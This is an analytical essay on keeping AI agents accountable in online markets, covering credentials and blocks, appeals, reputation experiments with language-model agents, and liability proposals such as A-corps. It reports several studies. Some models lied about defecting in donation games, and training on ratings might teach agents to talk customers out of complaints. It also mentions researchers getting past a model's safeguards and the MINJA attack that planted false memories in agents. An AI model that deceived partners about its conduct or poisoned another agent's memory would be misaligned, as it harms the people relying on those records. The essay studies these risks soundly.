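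The difficulty is greater with agents. Suppose the seller's company is American, its programmer is Canadian and the customer is French. If the agent's credential names only the company, the service can't tell from it whether the programmer may work on the agent or whether the customer may receive its answers. The service can block access only as precisely as the information it has at the time allows. Credentials could prove a user's nationality without revealing anything else, but somebody would first have to check every user's papers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need such controls.

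The order was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its tests found several weaker models, including one from OpenAI, that could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, the shutdown did little to limit a determined attacker, who could switch models. This is Anthropic's account, and the letter didn't detail the government's concern.

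Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but the filter also refuses more harmless requests. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. The filter, which was not ready on 12 June, is a much narrower form of exclusion than the shutdown, because it refuses a type of request and leaves the user, the agent and the model in service.

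An agent built on Fable 5 would have stopped mid-job that evening, however good its record. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the agent's company could have switched to one of them, though any change of model makes the quality of an agent's work uncertain.

### Agents without labels and agents with good ones

An agent can avoid exclusion by using sites that don't require an ID. Those sites can try to detect disguised agents, but they will also block some people by mistake. Suppose a site receives a million unsigned visits, 20,000 from disguised agents and the rest from people. A detector that catches 90 percent of the agents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the people will stop 18,000 agents and 9,800 people, so more than a third of those it stops are human. Cloudflare therefore lets sites challenge suspicious visitors, so that people can prove they are human and continue.

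As with traceability, it is more practical to require identification only for acts that can do serious harm, such as taking prepayments. This leaves out harms that an agent can cause without anyone's permission, such as a break-in, which ordinary security has to prevent.

A valid ID also doesn't show what its holder intends. According to the summary of *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026), the web's new identity layer for agents will reveal who is requesting access, but not whether to grant it. A service therefore needs limits on what newly admitted agents may do, such as one open order at a time. The ID becomes useful after the first theft, when the marketplace can refuse the same key, but that is too late to protect the first victim.

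### Who controls the gate

A company that can exclude agents may use this power against its competitors. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and show customers more advertising (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon's stated reason was security, since Perplexity's Comet can log in to customers' accounts and place orders, and both motives could be real.

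In comments on McCarthy's article, the legal scholar Eric Goldman accepts that site operators need the power to repel attacks, but expects them to claim more power than they need. Such overreach is more dangerous when the gatekeeper is larger. Cloudflare handles around 20 percent of the world's web traffic, according to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*, so its judgment of a bot can affect that bot's access to many sites. But Cloudflare published its test, and its customers decide whether to block AI crawlers. A shop that bans every agent except its own offers no comparable check. One safeguard would be to require large platforms to apply the same published security test to their own agents and everyone else's.

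AI providers have similar power over the agents that run on their models. Biometric Update notes that each provider sets its own criteria for suspending access, without consistent independent oversight.

### Mistakes and appeals

Some exclusions will be wrong, and waiting for certainty would cost customers money. Suppose a dishonest seller would steal all 4,000 dollars of a week's prepayments, while an honest one would lose 1,000 dollars of profit if the marketplace blocked it for the week. If p is the probability that the seller is dishonest, a block prevents more loss than it causes when

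4,000p > 1,000(1 − p),

which means when p is above 20 percent. But if a marketplace blocks every seller at exactly that level of suspicion, four out of five of them will be honest. The rule can be right on average and still ruin a lot of innocent businesses, especially if a review takes months.

A quick appeal reduces this harm. The excluded company needs to know which agent or key the block covers, what evidence supports it, and when someone with no stake in the outcome will decide the appeal. Escrow may make the block unnecessary until that decision.

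Anthropic accepted in June that governments should be able to stop unsafe models, but wanted a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It complained that it had received only verbal evidence. The government could hold a confidential review within days of a block, even if the threat is too urgent for a hearing beforehand and publishing a way around a safeguard would help attackers. Controls on Fable 5 ended after Anthropic and the government worked together on the safeguards. A small company whose seller agent is blocked is unlikely to have that option.

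### What blocking the seller's credential achieves

If the marketplace refuses the credential of "listclean-seller", customers there can no longer prepay that agent. The block applies whichever model the company runs under that name, and it also stops a thief who has copied the key. If the issuer revokes the credential, other marketplaces that check for revocation will refuse the agent too. Its two sub-agents lose the authority it gave them once their tokens expire.

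The company can still sell through its own website or a marketplace that doesn't check, and it can return under a new name. Its other agents keep working unless the block covers all of them. A payment provider can prevent more of this by refusing the company as a merchant, because the company then loses the income from every agent that uses the same account.

The block doesn't refund customers or delete the address lists they have uploaded. If the 9 customers who complained each paid 200 dollars, they still have to recover 1,800 dollars from the company.

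## Whether agents change their conduct when a record is kept

Blocking the seller agent works no matter how the agent reacts, but a rating can deter it only if it behaves differently when it knows a record is kept. Researchers can test this by comparing how a language-model agent behaves when it is told that later partners will see its actions with how it behaves when it believes nobody will find out.

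According to *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), models cooperate more with counterparts who have a good reputation. A customer's agent that behaves this way will avoid badly rated sellers, but this doesn't show that a seller's agent will deliver more files to protect its own rating.

### One round, in public or in private

The most direct test comes from *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), which uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing, so a player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does.

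Each model played single rounds against strangers. In the public condition, the prompt said that future opponents would see the model's choice and that it would change the model's public score. In the private condition, the prompt said that the choice was anonymous and would leave no record. Cooperation was 11.6 percentage points higher in public than in private for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 3.9 points higher for ordinary instruction-following models.

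Agents do change their conduct when a record is kept, but the effects are modest, and the models tested were small, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Each game also lasted only one round, so the future opponents never appeared. The test therefore measures how models react to being told that a record is kept, not how they behave after a record has put them at a disadvantage.

### CoopEval

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared reputation with other ways of getting self-interested agents to cooperate. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every prompt told the model to maximise its own points. The models played four games:

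- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 if only one defects
- a public goods game, in which three players decide whether to pay into a pot that grows by half and is then shared equally
- a traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers name a price from 2 to 5 and the lower price wins, so they tend to undercut each other down to 2
- a trust game, in which an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who multiplies it and decides whether to share the returns

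The trust game is the closest to the data-cleaning sale, with the investor as the customer who prepays.

In the reputation condition, a model met a new partner each round. The prompt said that future partners would see its action, that this might influence them, and that there was an 80 percent chance of another round. It then listed what the model and its current partner had done in the last three rounds and how many points they had received. A richer version also listed what the partner's earlier partners had done before meeting it, and so on. The prompt did not include a reputation score or identify which past actions were bad.

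Under repetition, by contrast, a model kept meeting the same partners and saw their recent moves. Under mediation, models could let a mediator choose their moves according to a published plan, such as "cooperate if everyone delegates, otherwise defect". Under contracts, they could agree on payments tied to actions, so that a defector might have to compensate the other player. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

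The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the result if everyone defects and 100 the result if everyone cooperates fully.

| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Traveller's dilemma | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game, no mechanism | 10 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41 | 17 | 67 | 4 | 32 |
| Reputation, richer history | 36 | 10 | 43 | 2 | 23 |
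| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 89 | 36 | 59 |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 81 | 67 | 70 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 78 | 71 | 80 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, every act of cooperation adds the same amount to the total, so these figures are also cooperation rates in percent, with later rounds counting for less. Reputation raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from about 10 to 41 percent. In the trust game, the total depends only on whether the investor hands over the money, so the 67 shows that investors were often willing to do so. It doesn't measure how often their partners shared the returns, which is what the seller's customers would want to know.

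Reputation helped in three of the four games but did much less than repetition. The size of the differences surprised Tewolde and colleagues because they had proved that all the mechanisms can in principle sustain full cooperation (for reputation, the proof uses the richer history). They also mention an older experiment in which people gave more when a third party, rather than the recipient, would repay them, though it studied a somewhat different kind of reciprocity.

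The way models treated each other's records suggests one reason. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, so they did punish bad conduct. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. This comparison is flawed because no model has a history in the first round, and models may start out friendlier. If agents in an open market behaved like this, however, they would treat newcomers better than sellers with good records, the reverse of the dues that Friedman and Resnick found necessary, and a seller would gain by repeatedly taking a new identity.

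Contracts did best, and they work more like a stake than a rating. Once every player has signed, the payments change what each action earns, so a model doesn't have to guess how strangers will interpret its past actions. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models earned more, payoffs under repetition, mediation and contracts rose to 99 or 100 on the same scale. They couldn't run this simulation for reputation, because reputation results can't be split into separate match-ups between models.

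In the reputation condition, a model learns that others will see its record and also sees theirs, so either could change its conduct. The opening round comes closer to separating the two effects, because the model can respond only to the prospect of a record. In that round, all the models except the two Gemini versions free-rode in the public goods game and undercut in the traveller's dilemma 50 to 100 percent of the time. The same models were only slightly hesitant to cooperate in the trust game.

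### Why richer histories did not help

In theory, a richer history should help agents tell a cheat from someone who punished a cheat. Suppose a seller refuses to serve a customer who often reverses payments after receiving files. A simple record shows only the refusal, so the next customer may think badly of the seller. A record that includes the customer's past would show that the refusal was justified. The proof by Tewolde and colleagues relies on this kind of information.

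The models nevertheless earned less with the richer history, 23 compared with 32. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models handle long histories badly, and note that people also tend to judge others by simple rules. Another possible reason is that each agent must decide for itself whether a past defection was justified. If two agents disagree, a punishment that one considers fair looks like cheating to the other, and retaliation spreads. Another model classified the players' written reasoning as uncertain about the other players' intentions or strategies in 58 percent of the decisions under reputation.

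The evidence that extra information does harm is not very strong, though. Most of the gap comes from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues also varied how many past rounds the record covered:

| Rounds shown | Cooperation, partner's record only | Cooperation, richer history |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 54% |
| 3 | 41% | 36% |
| 4 | 42% | 41% |

With two rounds, the richer history did slightly better, but each setting ran only three times, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that more detail didn't produce the improvement that is possible in theory.

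### Gossip among self-interested agents

Vallinder and Hughes ran experiments on reputation in 2024 using the donor game, in which one player can give up a small amount so that another gains a larger amount. They matched each model only with copies of itself and gave players information about past moves from a central source.

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced central access with gossip. Their agents also played a donation game, and no pair met twice, so no agent could repay a favour directly. After each decision, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. Later donors could read all the messages before deciding whether to help. Every agent was instructed in its prompt to pursue its own long-term interest. In the control condition, the same agents played without gossip.

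Without gossip, six of the eight models never donated, and the average donation rate was about 6 percent. Gossip raised the average to 86 percent. DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode went from 0 to 100 percent, and GPT-4o Mini from 36 to 99. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate with gossip, 60 percent, and its rate varied a lot between runs. The prompts described the game as open-ended, but each agent made only four donation decisions, so the experiment provides little evidence about conduct over hundreds of orders.

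These effects are much larger than those in CoopEval. The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but it seems important that gossip messages include a judgement, such as that a donor acted selfishly, whereas CoopEval listed only moves and points. Zhu and colleagues tested this by replacing the messages with a 1 or a 0. Cooperation fell sharply when agents had no shared understanding of what the numbers meant. Even when the prompt explained that 1 was good and 0 was bad, several models cooperated less than with full messages. Numbers may therefore influence agents less than written reviews do, especially where reviewers use different scales, as they do on the ERC-8004 registries.

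Gossip also held up fairly well against abuse. When an agent always defected and stayed silent, the others gave it less and less. In another test, two attackers always defected, praised each other and made false complaints about everyone else. With most of the models, the other agents still earned more than the attackers because they compared the gossip with their own experience. A first-time customer of a data-cleaning service has no such experience to compare with its reviews.

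### RepuNet and the choice of partners

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) let agents choose whom to deal with. They created 20 agents with GPT-4o mini, some with prosocial preferences and others with selfish ones. Under their system, RepuNet, each agent writes an assessment of its partner and of its own standing after every encounter. It also decides whether to keep the connection, and it may gossip.

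The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and traded as investors and trustees. In the trading scenario, the trustee promises to divide the profit in a certain way, receives the money and can then break the promise, much as the seller can. Ren and colleagues ran each scenario five times and averaged cooperation over the last five rounds.

| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Trading |
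|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The effects were large, and most of the benefit came from the reputations. Gossip added only 2 to 4 points when agents already had reputations. About 90 percent of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive, so it gave little warning about bad partners. The small gain from gossip is consistent with the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose agents had no other way to learn about strangers.

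It is less clear whether individual agents changed their conduct. If ten agents always cooperate, ten always cheat, and they meet at random, half of all moves are cooperative. If the cooperative agents then trade only with each other and the cheats are left with no partners, all remaining moves are cooperative, although no agent has changed. In RepuNet, cooperative agents did form clusters, and badly rated agents became isolated. Ren and colleagues believe that agents also regulated their own behaviour, but the cooperation rates don't distinguish this from the effect of agents choosing their partners. An experiment could separate the two by letting agents keep reputations while software pairs them at random.

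Besides keeping a record, RepuNet prompts an agent to describe its own standing after each encounter, which reminds the agent that others are judging it.

### What the experimenters hold fixed

In these repeated games, an agent keeps its name for the whole game, so "Agent #10" in CoopEval can't cheat and return as Agent #11. Its model and basic instructions also stay the same between rounds. The experimenters' software puts the record into the agent's input, so even a model with no memory of its own can take it into account.

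Hu and colleagues think reputation needs these conditions, among others, to work, and they expect real agents to lack them. Whether or not a language model can be punished, the experiments show that it can change its behaviour in response to a record. But the experiments supply the conditions artificially, so they don't show that reputation would work on an open market.

To give the seller agent the same conditions, the company would have to include the rating, recent complaints and their effect on orders in the instructions for every job. When the model changes, the old evidence could expire, as *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes. Experimenters could instead keep the record, swap the model halfway through a game, and see whether the new model protects the reputation the old one earned.

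### Calculation, imitation or disposition

When a record improves an agent's conduct, at least three explanations are possible. The model may calculate from the payoffs in its prompt that cheating now will lose it points later. It may imitate human writing about reputation, since its training text includes many characters who behave well when others are watching. Or it may have a lasting disposition to protect its record, which carries over to new tasks without a reminder.

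Two changes to an experiment would help to tell these apart.

| Change | If the model calculates | If it imitates | If it has a lasting disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce that this is the last round, but keep the talk of reputation | It starts cheating | It keeps cooperating | It keeps cooperating |
| Keep the record and payoffs, but replace words such as "reputation" and "gossip" with neutral codes | It keeps cooperating | It starts cheating | It keeps cooperating |

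A model that passed both tests might still be responding to something else in the prompt. To show that the disposition lasts, researchers would have to give the agent an unrelated task in a fresh session. The instructions wouldn't mention a record, but the agent could look up its rating. An agent with the disposition would check the rating and give something up to keep it high.

The evidence that agents calculate is strongest for reasoning models. Zhu and colleagues found that these models mostly refused to cooperate in games with a known end, even with gossip. In open-ended games, they generally cooperated more when future payoffs counted for more. In theory, cooperation can survive if γ, the value of a point in the next round relative to a point now, is at least c/b, the cost-to-benefit ratio from the Nowak and Sigmund condition.

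CoopEval's results fit this explanation less well. In its prisoner's dilemma, cooperation under the simpler reputation condition fell from 54 to 32 percent as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 90 percent. A longer future should make a good record more valuable, so an agent that calculated its payoffs competently wouldn't become less cooperative. The models' written reasons mostly concerned their own payoffs and strategic stability, but such reasons aren't reliable evidence of what produced a model's choice.

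Some chat models look more like imitators. When gossip was possible, they kept cooperating in games with a known end, where cooperating didn't benefit them. But models imitate people's actual behaviour poorly. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares models with human results in several games. People cooperate in about 20 to 50 percent of cases across studies of the prisoner's dilemma, while every model tested either cooperated far more or didn't cooperate at all. In a public goods game, where people's contributions usually decline, only one of eleven models reduced its contributions. The very cooperative models may be imitating what people say about good conduct, but that doesn't explain the models that never cooperate.

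There is little evidence that agents have a lasting disposition to protect their records. In CoopEval, reputation had a large effect in the trust game and none in the traveller's dilemma, which is hard to reconcile with a general concern for one's record. But the traveller's dilemma is harder to reason about, so a model might be disposed to protect its record there and still fail to work out how.

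The explanation matters to the seller's customers. An agent that weighs gains against losses will deliver as long as it would lose more than it gained by stealing, but may keep the money on the last day before the company closes the account. An agent that imitates may be honest even then, but could change after the company rewords the agent's instructions. Only a lasting disposition to be honest would protect customers in both cases.

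### Hidden conduct, lost memory and new names

Two 2026 experiments combine reputation with deception. In one variant of the game run by Zhu and colleagues, donors report their own conduct and can lie about it. The strong reasoning models stayed mostly cooperative and honest. Some weaker models defected and claimed to have cooperated, which eventually lowered their own payoffs. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* uses a game about sustainability. Its agents stay in a fixed network and their prompts never change, so the design can't show how agents would adapt if others cut ties with them.

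The effect of memory is harder to isolate. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), GPT-5.1 agents play repeated games of Avalon, in which some players secretly work against the group. After each game, the agents learn everyone's role and write notes about one another, which they can use in later games. A test closer to the seller's situation would erase only one player's notes, because customers may remember a theft that the agent has forgotten. Zhu and colleagues found that removing agents' reflections on past rounds made little difference to most models, but this is a mild form of forgetting because it doesn't hide the public gossip from them.

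None of CoopEval, RepuNet and the gossip experiments let an agent discard a damaged name. The model by Gatta and colleagues, in which theft stops being profitable once starting over under a new name is expensive enough, could be the basis for an experiment that does. A seller agent with a good rating would play it once with cheap new names and once with expensive ones. An agent guided only by the stated payoffs should steal when new names are cheap and stay honest when they are expensive. If it stayed honest in both cases, something other than those payoffs would be restraining it.

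## Whether reputational pressure is restored or moved to humans

The experimenters in these games gave agents lasting names and showed them their records, which nobody does reliably on the open internet. Hu and colleagues go further and argue that reputation can't work on language-model agents because they have nothing for a bad reputation to act on. If they are right, a marketplace's ratings of a seller agent discipline only the company behind it, if they discipline anyone.

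### The argument against agent reputation

The argument has six steps:

1. Reputation keeps conduct good only where eight conditions hold.
2. People meet these conditions because they have bodies, which last, suffer and are hard to duplicate.
3. Language-model agents have four features that break the conditions.
4. The features are part of what such agents are, so better engineering won't remove them.
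5. Punishing the operator instead works only while there is an operator who has control and whom others can find.
6. Governance should therefore constrain agents in advance instead of punishing them afterwards.

The four features are swappable parts, a character that changes with the prompt and drifts during use, memory that others can wipe or edit, and copies that take almost no resources to make.

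| Condition | What it means for the seller | Features that break it, according to Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Next week's seller is the one that customers rated | Swappable parts, cheap copies |
| Costly identity | A new name costs a cheat more than it gains | Swappable parts, cheap copies |
| Behavioural continuity | Past deliveries predict future ones | Swappable parts, changeable character |
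| Iteration | The same seller keeps trading | Swappable parts, changeable character |
| Observability | Others can learn how the seller really behaves | Swappable parts, changeable character |
| Memory | Both the seller and the market remember the missing file | Detachable memory, cheap copies |
| Sanction sensitivity | Losing orders hurts the seller | Detachable memory, cheap copies |
| Social learning | Other sellers see the punishment and take note | Detachable memory, cheap copies |

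Hu and colleagues compare an agent's rating to a credit score for someone with dissociative identity disorder, in which separate personality states share a body and have gaps in memory. The score is attached to a name, but the behaviour depends on which state is in control. Courts have treated each state as a person, treated the states only as symptoms, and treated the body as the responsible unit, without settling on one approach. The comparison describes the identification problem well, but a company chooses its selling agent's model and instructions, while nobody chooses which state takes over in a patient.

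The claim that all eight conditions are necessary is too strong. Hu and colleagues write that cooperation collapses when new names are free, but in Friedman and Resnick's model, free names only mean that newcomers must accept worse treatment until they build a reputation. Sanction sensitivity and social learning matter only for deterrence, because customers can use a record to avoid a seller even if it doesn't respond to sanctions or learn.

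The claim that engineering can't help is also doubtful. Hu and colleagues attribute RepuNet's good results to conditions that the experimenters supplied, so engineering can provide those conditions, at least in a laboratory. Their remedy includes configuration binding, with the agent's reputation reset after every change, which makes sense only if a reputation tied to a fixed configuration means something. The diagnosis is largely correct, though, in that the four features describe how companies run most agents today.

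### Does a sanction have to hurt?

Hu and colleagues write that "exclusion must hurt", or deterrence collapses. They cite brain studies in which social exclusion activated a region also involved in physical pain. They also cite the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, who could still reason but failed badly in social life after losing the bodily feelings that normally guide decisions. París (2026) makes a related objection in *Milei's proposal for companies without human staff*, opposing full legal personality for entities that lack consciousness, morality and the capacity to suffer.

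These studies show how people come to care about their reputation, but not that a seller must care about its record for the record to affect its behavior. Nowak and Sigmund's condition, q > c / b, has no term for suffering. An ordinary program could follow the rule "if the rating is below 4.5, take no new orders until every old file has gone out". Nobody would think this program was in pain, but it would become a more reliable seller after complaints lowered its rating.

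A better reason for concern is that this kind of sensitivity disappears easily. The company can delete the rule, whereas people can't decide to stop minding when others shun them. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", in which somebody adds a statement to an agent's context that it has been punished. The agent may express remorse and resolve to do better, but all of this is lost when the context resets.

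Retribution might require an agent that can suffer. Hu and colleagues cite a survey of 3,559 people in which respondents wanted to punish AI systems but recognised that this would achieve neither deterrence nor retribution.

### Frozen weights and owners who can change them

A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so nine complaints do not change the seller's model. Hu and colleagues conclude that sanctions leave no lasting change in the agent that receives them.

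But an agent that reads its current rating before each job doesn't have to remember how it got that rating, though it does need a source it can trust. Hu and colleagues cite an attack called MINJA, which planted false memories in agents with 98.2 percent success using only ordinary queries. A rival could use a similar attack to give the seller false memories of customer complaints. A signed record from the marketplace would be harder to fake than the agent's own notes.

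The weights also stay fixed only until the developer trains a new version or the company switches to another model. Over a year, the seller's conduct could improve a lot in response to complaints, even though no single version of the model learned anything. Hu and colleagues reply that retraining is a technical process that operators perform, not moral growth in the agent. That seems right, and it means the pressure to correct the agent falls on the people who can replace its weights.

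They also argue that excluding an agent is futile, because anyone can delete one instance and start an identical one seconds later. That is true of excluding an instance, but a marketplace would block the seller's credential or payment account, and starting a new instance doesn't create a new credential or account.

### Corporations have no bodies either

Companies protect their reputations even though they lack bodies and can't feel shame. Hu and colleagues argue that corporate reputation ultimately depends on humans, who have bodies, because shareholders lose wealth, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs.

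This reply is a large concession because it implies that reputation can discipline something without a body, as long as the losses reach people who can change what it does. This holds for the seller agent while its company is solvent and paying attention. The remaining disagreement is about how often such people exist.

Their other replies concern the agent itself. They answer the objection that human identity is also fluid by saying that nobody can copy a person, reset them to an earlier state or silently replace them under the same name. They don't think safer models remove the problem, because safety is a property of one configuration, which the operator can change. They expect models that keep learning during use to remember sanctions better but behave less predictably. Less predictable behavior is a reason to give recent ratings more weight, but it doesn't rule out ratings.

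### Four routes from a bad record to better conduct

Suppose the marketplace publishes the seller's record of 9 complaints in 412 orders, and fewer files go missing afterwards. This could have happened in four ways.

The agent may have read its record and changed its behavior. In this case, the company includes the rating and its effect on orders in the instructions for each job, and the model delivers because it expects a further drop in the rating to reduce its orders. The pressure then falls on the agent. The game experiments suggest this is possible, though the effect varied greatly between models and games. It also depends on the company, which decides whether the agent sees the rating and whether the agent's goals give it a reason to respond.

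Or the developer may have retrained the model. Leibo and colleagues compare this to the credit assignment problem in machine learning, which is how to send an error signal to the part that caused it. The seller might combine one firm's model with another's fine-tuning and a third's data, and 9 complaints on one marketplace may reach none of these firms. Even if the complaints do reach them, the pressure falls on the developer, because training changes the model whether or not the model expected a sanction. Training on ratings can also teach a model to please raters, and it may get better at talking customers out of complaints than at delivering files.

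A reputation system may improve results only because customers move to better sellers. If two selling agents get 50 orders each, and one delivers 99 percent of its files and the other 75 percent, customers receive 87 of 100 files. If 90 of the 100 orders go to the better agent, customers receive about 97, although neither agent has changed. This doesn't require an agent to remember, fear or understand anything, so most of the argument about suffering doesn't apply. It does require a record that predicts future conduct. Losing orders puts pressure on an agent only if it notices the loss and its goals depend on those orders.

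Finally, the company may have feared for its income. If the complaints lead to five fewer orders a week, it loses 250 dollars in weekly profit, which is reason enough to add a program that blocks new orders while an old file is overdue. The pressure falls on the company, and the agent may never process any information about its reputation.

The routes are not independent, because whether the agent sees its rating and whether the developer hears about the failures often depend on the company's fear of losing money. So even when a record influences the agent, it is usually because a human arranged it. An exception would be an agent that looks up its own rating and needs customer orders to pursue its goals, though somebody would still have given it those goals.

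### When the loss falls on the owner

On this evidence, identifiers and records mostly move the sanction to people. Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's services with identifiable operators. They expect this arrangement to get worse as agents hire other agents, until the human at the end of the chain takes the blame for decisions they neither understood nor controlled. They call such a person a "moral crumple zone".

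Blaming someone who had no control may be unfair, and it deters poorly. Suppose the seller relies on another firm's postcode agent, which uses a third agent that suddenly starts returning false data. If the seller's company has to pay, the customer at least gets compensation, and the company may stop using suppliers it can't check. But a fine can't get the company to take a precaution that nobody knew about.

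Owners may also avoid paying by arguing that they could not foresee or control what happened. Leibo and colleagues warn that owners would then keep the profits while customers carried the risk. *Law at the Speed of AI* counters that the law generally requires only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, so an agent's known unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. This argument is convincing for missing files, but less so for a kind of harm that nobody has seen before.

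Strict liability would make the company pay whether or not it was careless. *Law at the Speed of AI* raises the concern that this would discourage the use of agents unless companies had a practical way to manage and insure against the exposure. The seller's exposure to claims from cheated customers is small, although a leaked address list could bankrupt it. If the company had to pay every cheated customer 200 dollars on top of a refund, 9 cases in 412 orders would cost it an average of 4.37 dollars per order. It would probably go on trading and might not try to find the fault.

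Hu and colleagues also worry that a score can shift blame away from the owner. Users trust a highly rated agent with more important work, and when it fails, they focus on the rating, for which no one is responsible. The marketplace might tell the customer that the seller had a delivery rate of 97.8 percent and that she accepted the risk. Ratings could also lead regulators to think that someone is already dealing with the problem. These dangers are plausible, but Hu and colleagues offer no case in which an agent's rating has shielded its operator. A marketplace could avoid most of this by showing the company's name next to the score and stating that a good rating doesn't limit the customer's claims.

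### Agents without a principal

Reputational pressure cannot be moved to humans when there is nobody to receive the sanction. Hu and colleagues list agents that other agents created, abandoned agents that are still running, and agents deployed by a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that runs on rules written into blockchain programs. They cite agents on blockchains that already reproduce and control their own wallets. They believe the web is moving towards such cases but give no figures, so it is hard to say how common agents without a principal are.

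Leibo and colleagues expect ownerless AI agents to become common, and not just in spam and crime. In one of their examples, people get used to having an AI settle a certain kind of dispute and keep using it after its owner dies. The AI may work well for years and then start to do harm because the world has changed. If many payments or supply chains depend on it by then, switching it off will also do harm.

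Suppose the seller's company dissolves, but its server contract renews automatically from the agent's account and customers keep prepaying. This removes one of the four routes, the company's fear of bad reviews. The agent could still read its record if the company left instructions to do so, and customers could still choose another seller. The model's developer might still retrain the model, but has little reason to do so for an abandoned customer. A marketplace can also seize a stake that the company deposited earlier, or close the account.

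An agent with no principal usually still depends on services from other people, such as server rental and payment processing. Leibo and colleagues point out that the most expensive part, the underlying model, comes from a few identifiable firms, which could refuse agents that lack valid credentials. An agent that runs on a freely downloadable model avoids that check but still has to pay for computing power.

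### A corporation run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues want to give the law something other than an individual human to sanction. An algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is a company that humans own and AIs run. It can own property, make contracts and appear in court. For the seller it would work like this:

1. The human owners register the A-corp and disclose who they are. The state issues it a digital certificate.
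2. The owners give the certificate to an AI manager.
3. The manager gives narrower permissions to other agents. One may accept orders, for example, and another may buy postal data.
4. The A-corp has legally accepted an order only if the acceptance carries its certificate.
5. A customer whose file doesn't arrive sues the A-corp, which pays out of its own assets. Its owners may also be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

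The hope is that this puts pressure on the AIs too. Whatever an AI wants to achieve, it needs money and computing power, which it would hold through the A-corp. If the A-corp has to pay damages, the manager has fewer resources for its goals, so it has a reason to deliver files and to share control only with agents that want the same things. A-corps whose agents work against each other should eventually run out of money, and the survivors should behave like single agents with coherent goals.

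This is an ambitious way to obtain the thick identity that Arbel and colleagues think deterrence requires, without having to find an agent's boundaries inside the software. But it depends on enforcement. A stolen prepayment earns the seller 150 dollars more than an honest order. If only one victim in three sues, and lost reputation plays no role, a court would have to award more than 450 dollars per case to make theft less profitable than an honest order. With weaker enforcement, the A-corps that survive would be coherent but dishonest.

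A manager that only wants to finish today's task or raise this week's balance would also care little about what the A-corp can afford next year. The owners can choose a manager with longer-term goals, but then the agent's response to sanctions again depends on a human decision. Hu and colleagues see the A-corp as a useful complement to their own view, but say it restructures liability without making the agent itself respond to its reputation.

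### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill for a new companies law on 29 May 2026 that would provide for automated companies, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. Article 14 defines an automated company as one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for ordinary operations. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes the liability rule, which would make the company answer with its own assets for damage its agents cause. The company would also have to include the word "Automatizada" in its name.

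iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados operadas por inteligencia artificial* makes clear that the company, not the AI model, would hold legal personality. A customer could sue "ListClean Automatizada" but not the model that skipped her file.

President Javier Milei and the historian Yuval Noah Harari disagreed in public about whether an AI company would fear punishment. Harari argued that an AI would be reckless because it can't go to prison, but also that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death for it. In Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), Milei replied that these claims contradict each other and that AI firms would probably take fewer risks than human ones. He added that he would rather have a company's assets to claim against than no protection at all.

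Whether an AI avoids bankruptcy depends on its goals, so neither man's prediction holds for AI in general. An agent has a reason to be careful if it needs the company's money for later plans, but not if its task ends soon. An agent that is already close to bankruptcy may gamble. The argument about assets is stronger because it doesn't depend on the AI's goals, but it fails if the company has almost none.

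Arbel and colleagues support Milei's general idea but criticise the bill, calling Article 14 "A label, not a leash" in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog). A victim has to know which company's agent did the damage, but the bill provides no agent registry, digital keys or disclosure of who owns the company. Their proposal would make registration mandatory in high-stakes fields such as finance and health care, so it might not cover a business that cleans address lists.

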